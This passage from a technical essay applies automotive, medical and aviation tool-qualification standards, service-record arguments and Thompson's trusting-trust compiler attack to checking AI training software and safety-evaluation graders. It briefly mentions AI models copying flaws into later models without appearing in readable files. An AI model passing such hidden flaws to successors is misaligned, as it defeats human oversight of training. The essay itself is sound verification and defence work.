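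If a laboratory has its own communication code, the test should extend down to that layer. People should write a slow version of the code and compare its results with the original's. For DeepEP, they can use ordinary send and receive calls and a few small experts. Each expert should multiply its input by its expert number, because if every expert returned its input unchanged, a token sent to the wrong expert would still come back looking right. A token with the value 10 that goes to expert 2 with a weight of 0.75 and to expert 5 with a weight of 0.25 should come back as 10 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 5), or 27.5. If the code sends it to expert 4 instead of 5, the result is 25.

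## How other fields decide which software may be trusted without rebuilding

A laboratory that accepts NCCL or cuBLAS as given needs some reason to trust it. Makers of cars, medical devices and aircraft have the same problem, because they build dangerous products with software that other companies wrote. Their safety standards make them work out what an error in that software could do and whether anyone would notice, but rarely make them rewrite it.

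### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. One part covers software tools such as compilers and test programs, which can introduce a fault into the car or fail to find one, even though they never run in it.

A guideline from the German electrical industry's association, ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), explains how carmakers and their suppliers rate a tool. They first decide its impact. If they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor miss one, the tool gets TI1. Otherwise it gets TI2. They then rate their confidence that something would prevent or detect the malfunction, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low). Together the two ratings give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

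| Impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the team can use the tool without qualifying it. At the other two levels the team must qualify the tool first. Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* lists four ways to do so: show that the tool has worked for the same purpose before, evaluate how its supplier developed it, test it, or show that the supplier followed a safety standard. The choice of method also depends on how dangerous a failure in the car would be, on a scale from ASIL A to ASIL D.

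A tool confidence level (TCL) describes one use of a tool, so vendors who advertise that their product has "achieved" a TCL are misleading their customers, according to Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. In one of ZVEI's examples, a program that generates C code gets TCL3 if nobody checks its output, but TCL1 if the team fully tests and reviews the code or compares it with the output of a second generator. An AI coding agent also generates code, so on this logic its rating would depend on how its code is checked afterwards.

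Adding checks often takes less work than qualifying tools. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed a real chain of 37 tools with 136 different uses. At first, 11 of the tools needed qualification, but after the team added checks, only one did. Most of the added checks were easy, such as having somebody read a log of the commands sent to the compiler. The analysis took about two days per tool. Most of the team worked for Validas, which develops software for this kind of analysis, so they had an interest in showing that it is worthwhile.

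### A kernel, a collective library and a grader

Training software is in a similar position to a carmaker's tools, since both produce or test the product without being part of it, although ISO 26262 was not written for AI training. The ratings here are judgements, and another engineer might set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Part | Existing check | Impact | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
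| Attention kernel used in training | Engineers watch the loss | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| The same kernel | Differential test against a reference, with tensors from real runs | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| NCCL | Boundary check with every protocol and many list lengths | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Grader for a safety evaluation | None | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| The same grader | A second grader, and recorded runs with known violations | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |

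The kernel benefits most from a reference, because the correct output can be calculated from the formula for attention. NCCL gets only a medium rating because some of its faults could depend on timing or on the number of GPUs, and a test on eight GPUs would miss them. A laboratory could also compare the weights of different copies of the model after each step. That would reveal whether one GPU received a different total from the rest, but not whether every GPU received the same wrong total.

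The grader is the hardest of the three to rate. ZVEI rates a pair of code generators TD1 because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. But two graders could easily share a mistake if the people who wrote them relied on the same flawed task description, as with the broken coding tasks that OpenAI found.

A rebuild can therefore improve a layer's rating as well as test people's skills, because it gives the laboratory a second version to compare. The comparison only works if the two versions are independent. Slotosch and colleagues give the example of a team that uses the same compiler for its product and its test program. The test will probably reveal any damage the compiler does to the product, but a faulty product may pass if the compiler damages the test program. PyTorch could cause the same problem when a rebuilt layer and its reference both run on it. Engineers can reduce the risk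 by calculating a few of the expected values on an ordinary processor with a different library.

The rating also holds only while the check is in place. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool can invalidate the argument for trusting the one that remains. If a laboratory leaves its fast kernel out of a rebuild test because it can check the kernel against a good reference, it has to keep that reference working.

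### What medical and aircraft makers do about parts they cannot inspect

The medical software standard IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which covers general-purpose software not developed for a medical device and older software without adequate development records. An open-source library can be SOUP even if anyone can read its code.

A manufacturer may use software of unknown provenance (SOUP) without inspecting its source. But if a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must write down what it needs the component to do, how well, and on what hardware and software. It must record the exact version. If unexpected results from the component could contribute to a hazard, it must read the supplier's published list of known bugs and judge whether any matter. It also needs a procedure for updates and for components the supplier no longer supports.

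A laboratory could write most of this for NCCL in a few days. Stating what the library must do is useful because the boundary check can then test each requirement. The bug list is less reassuring because it contains only faults that somebody has recognised.

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C for the software that flies and DO-330 for the tools they use to make it. They must qualify a tool when it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 has five levels, with TQL-1 the strictest. The level depends on what the tool does and on how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be:

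| What the tool does | Level A software (catastrophic failure) | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software and lets the team skip other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5 the user states what the tool must do and tests it in the environment where it will run, which doesn't require access to the source code. At TQL-1 the tool's developers must meet demands similar to those for the most critical aircraft software, including very thorough tests of the tool's own code. A team that used a code generator for flight controls without checking its output would have to qualify the generator at TQL-1. No current coding agent comes with the evidence for that, so in practice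 the team would have to verify the generated code.

Slotosch and colleagues point out that the aircraft levels, unlike the car levels, do not depend on whether a later step would catch the tool's errors. But in aviation, whether a tool needs qualification at all still depends on whether its output is verified.

The aircraft table puts far heavier demands on tools that produce software than on tools that check it, partly because an aircraft team has many separate checks. An AI laboratory may have only one evaluation for a particular danger, and a release decision may depend on it. In that case, following the table and putting the grader in the lowest class would be a mistake.

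### Does a good service record count as evidence?

A component that has worked for years may seem safe to leave out of a rebuild test. ISO 26262 formalizes this argument as "proven in use", which lets a carmaker substitute service records for some of the development evidence the standard would otherwise require.

Suppose a component causes dangerous incidents at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The standard requires 70% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, so this probability must be no more than 30%:

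T ≥ −ln 0.3 / λ ≈ 1.2 / λ

For ASIL D, the most dangerous class, the limit is one incident in a billion hours, and meeting it requires 1.2 billion hours of service without an incident. One incident raises the requirement to 2.4 billion. *Toward the application of ISO 26262 for real-life embedded mechatronic systems* (Astruc and Becker, 2010) calculates how long this takes if a company makes 40,000 parts a month and each runs for 396 hours a year. It takes 44 months with no incidents and 61 with one. The paper used a draft of the standard, but the 2018 edition still uses 70% confidence. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, uses 95% or more, which raises the factor of 1.2 to at least 3.

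At the ASIL D limit, a laboratory with 100,000 GPUs would have to run the same version of a library on all of them for 500 days. Even that requirement is too lenient, because the formula assumes that failures are independent. GPUs in a single training run mostly execute the same program on similar data, so one fault can affect all of them at once.

The record applies only to identical components. According to *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie* (Schlummer, 2012), the company must assess every planned change to the component, including bug fixes, new development tools and any settings that could affect safety. It must also assess changes around the component, such as an update to something the component communicates with. It can treat a change as harmless only if it shows that the change does not affect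 the safety of the whole system. Each component it counts must also have been in service for at least a year.

Engineers disagree about whether a failure should also reset the count. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* reports that some would fix any design fault and restart the count from zero. Its author doubts this is workable, partly because design faults can be hard to tell from random hardware failures.

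Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, uses an imaginary temperature sensor to show how a good record can mislead. The sensor's software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The maker then replaces some supporting chips with newer ones that are supposed to behave identically, and sells the sensor for a harsher plant. The new chips report errors more often, sometimes four at a time. After a few such bursts, the error log overflows and the software stops. In the old plants, errors like these led to a shutdown, so the software always restarted before the log was full. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although its safety rating allows only one failure in more than ten years.

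Anthropic's compiler bug, which stayed hidden until engineers removed a workaround, is a real example of the same kind. In both cases the faulty code had not changed, but something around it had.

Ladkin concludes that a service record is good evidence only if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones and the maker detects every failure. The second condition does not hold for the silent faults that matter most for a rebuild test. Hugging Face's Trainer averaged losses wrongly in very many training runs, and nearly all of those runs would have counted as successful service. Analog Devices adds that software does not wear out. An input either triggers a fault or doesn't, so a million hours of running on the same few inputs may be very weak evidence of reliability.

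### How often the layers change

Some layers release new versions much more often than others. In 2024, tiktoken, the tokenizer library that nanochat uses, had three numbered releases, NCCL had about five, PyTorch had nine and vLLM had more than 20. Each vLLM version was therefore the newest for only two or three weeks on average. A laboratory can keep using an old version for a year to build up a record, but it then misses a year of bug fixes. It would also have to avoid risky changes to the driver, the compiler and the GPUs.

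But these counts are a poor measure of risk. One of the three tiktoken releases rewrote the regular expressions that split text into chunks, to make them faster. As nanochat's digit rule shows, a small change to these expressions can alter a large share of the tokens. A new version of NCCL, by contrast, may add support for a network the laboratory does not own.

The argument from stability works best for the tokenizer, but engineers hardly need a service record there, because an exact comparison of the old and new versions' token numbers is much better evidence than a year without complaints. They can't compare two versions of vLLM as neatly, because correct versions may round differently and the results can depend on which requests share a batch.

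### Trusting nothing: Thompson, Wheeler and Guix

Some programmers have gone the other way and tried to trust as little existing software as possible. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described an attack on a compiler in three steps:

1. He changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
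2. He makes it recognise its own source code too. Whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to the result.
3. He installs the altered compiler and deletes the changes from the source.

Reading the source of the compiler or the login program does not reveal the attack, which the installed compiler passes on to each new version. A "proven in use" argument would not help either, since the compiler works perfectly until someone types the password.

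Anthropic has warned that its models could copy flaws into later models, which is a similar risk but involves no attacker. Such a flaw might pass from one generation to the next without appearing in any file that people read.

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a defence against Thompson's attack, and described it in full in his 2009 dissertation. Suppose a team has the source of compiler A and a finished copy of A that it doesn't trust. In the simplest case, A was built by compiling its own source. The team compiles A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, X, should behave like A, but its machine code will differ because T generated it. The team then uses X to compile A's source again and gets Y. If the untrusted copy is clean, it translates programs the same way X does, so Y should match it bit for bit. If it contains Thompson's attack, the two will differ.

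Compiler T may have bugs, as long as it compiles A correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. Wheeler used the method to check GCC, a major open-source compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. He also used it to detect an attack deliberately planted in a Lisp compiler. But the method requires the compiler's source code, so outsiders cannot use it on Nvidia's ptxas. It also requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input.

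Building software from source normally requires a compiler, which was itself built with an earlier compiler. Guix, an open-source system for building and installing software, used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made programs. In April 2023 its developers announced that they had reduced this seed to a 357-byte program that turns hexadecimal text into machine code. At a minute per byte, a person could check it in about six hours. Guix uses the seed to build a slightly more capable tool, then a simple assembler, a small C compiler, an old version of GCC and eventually a modern one.

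Getting there took about seven years from the start of GNU Mes, one of the main projects involved. A small group did much of the work, partly funded by grants. The build still needs a processor and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, and about 25 MB of prebuilt software to manage the steps. Its users must also read or trust the source of every program along the way.

For an AI laboratory, this would be a lot of work to protect against the wrong kind of fault. Guix can be used to verify that a program came from its published source, but the wrong average was in the published source of Hugging Face's Trainer, so even a perfect bootstrap would have reproduced it. The method is more useful against deliberate tampering, which a rebuild from a specification is not designed to find. A laboratory worried about tampering could build its open-source tools twice, on separately installed machines,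 and compare the results, which would take far less work than starting from 357 bytes.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

All these methods need a definition of correct behaviour. Astruc and Becker say that a team cannot qualify an existing component without its specification. For a car's code generator, the original model determines what the code should do. Wheeler can require that two files match exactly.

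Parts of an AI stack come close to this. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary file, AdamW is defined by five equations, and a collective sum has a correct answer apart from rounding. But nobody can completely specify which documents a safety filter should remove or which replies count as dangerous. People can label examples, but even careful labellers will disagree about some of them. For these layers, a TD1 rating would mean only that the software agrees with the labels.

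The trained model has no full specification either. Hugging Face's engineers could not say what SmolLM3's loss should have been after a trillion tokens. An engineer following ISO 26262 would have had no malfunction to report in the GPT-2 failure, because the attention kernel met its specification.

Comparing two trained models does not solve this the way comparing two compilers does. If a laboratory trained a second model with independent software, small rounding differences would give it different weights. Engineers could compare the models' behavior instead, but some differences would be harmless, and people would have to decide which ones were not.
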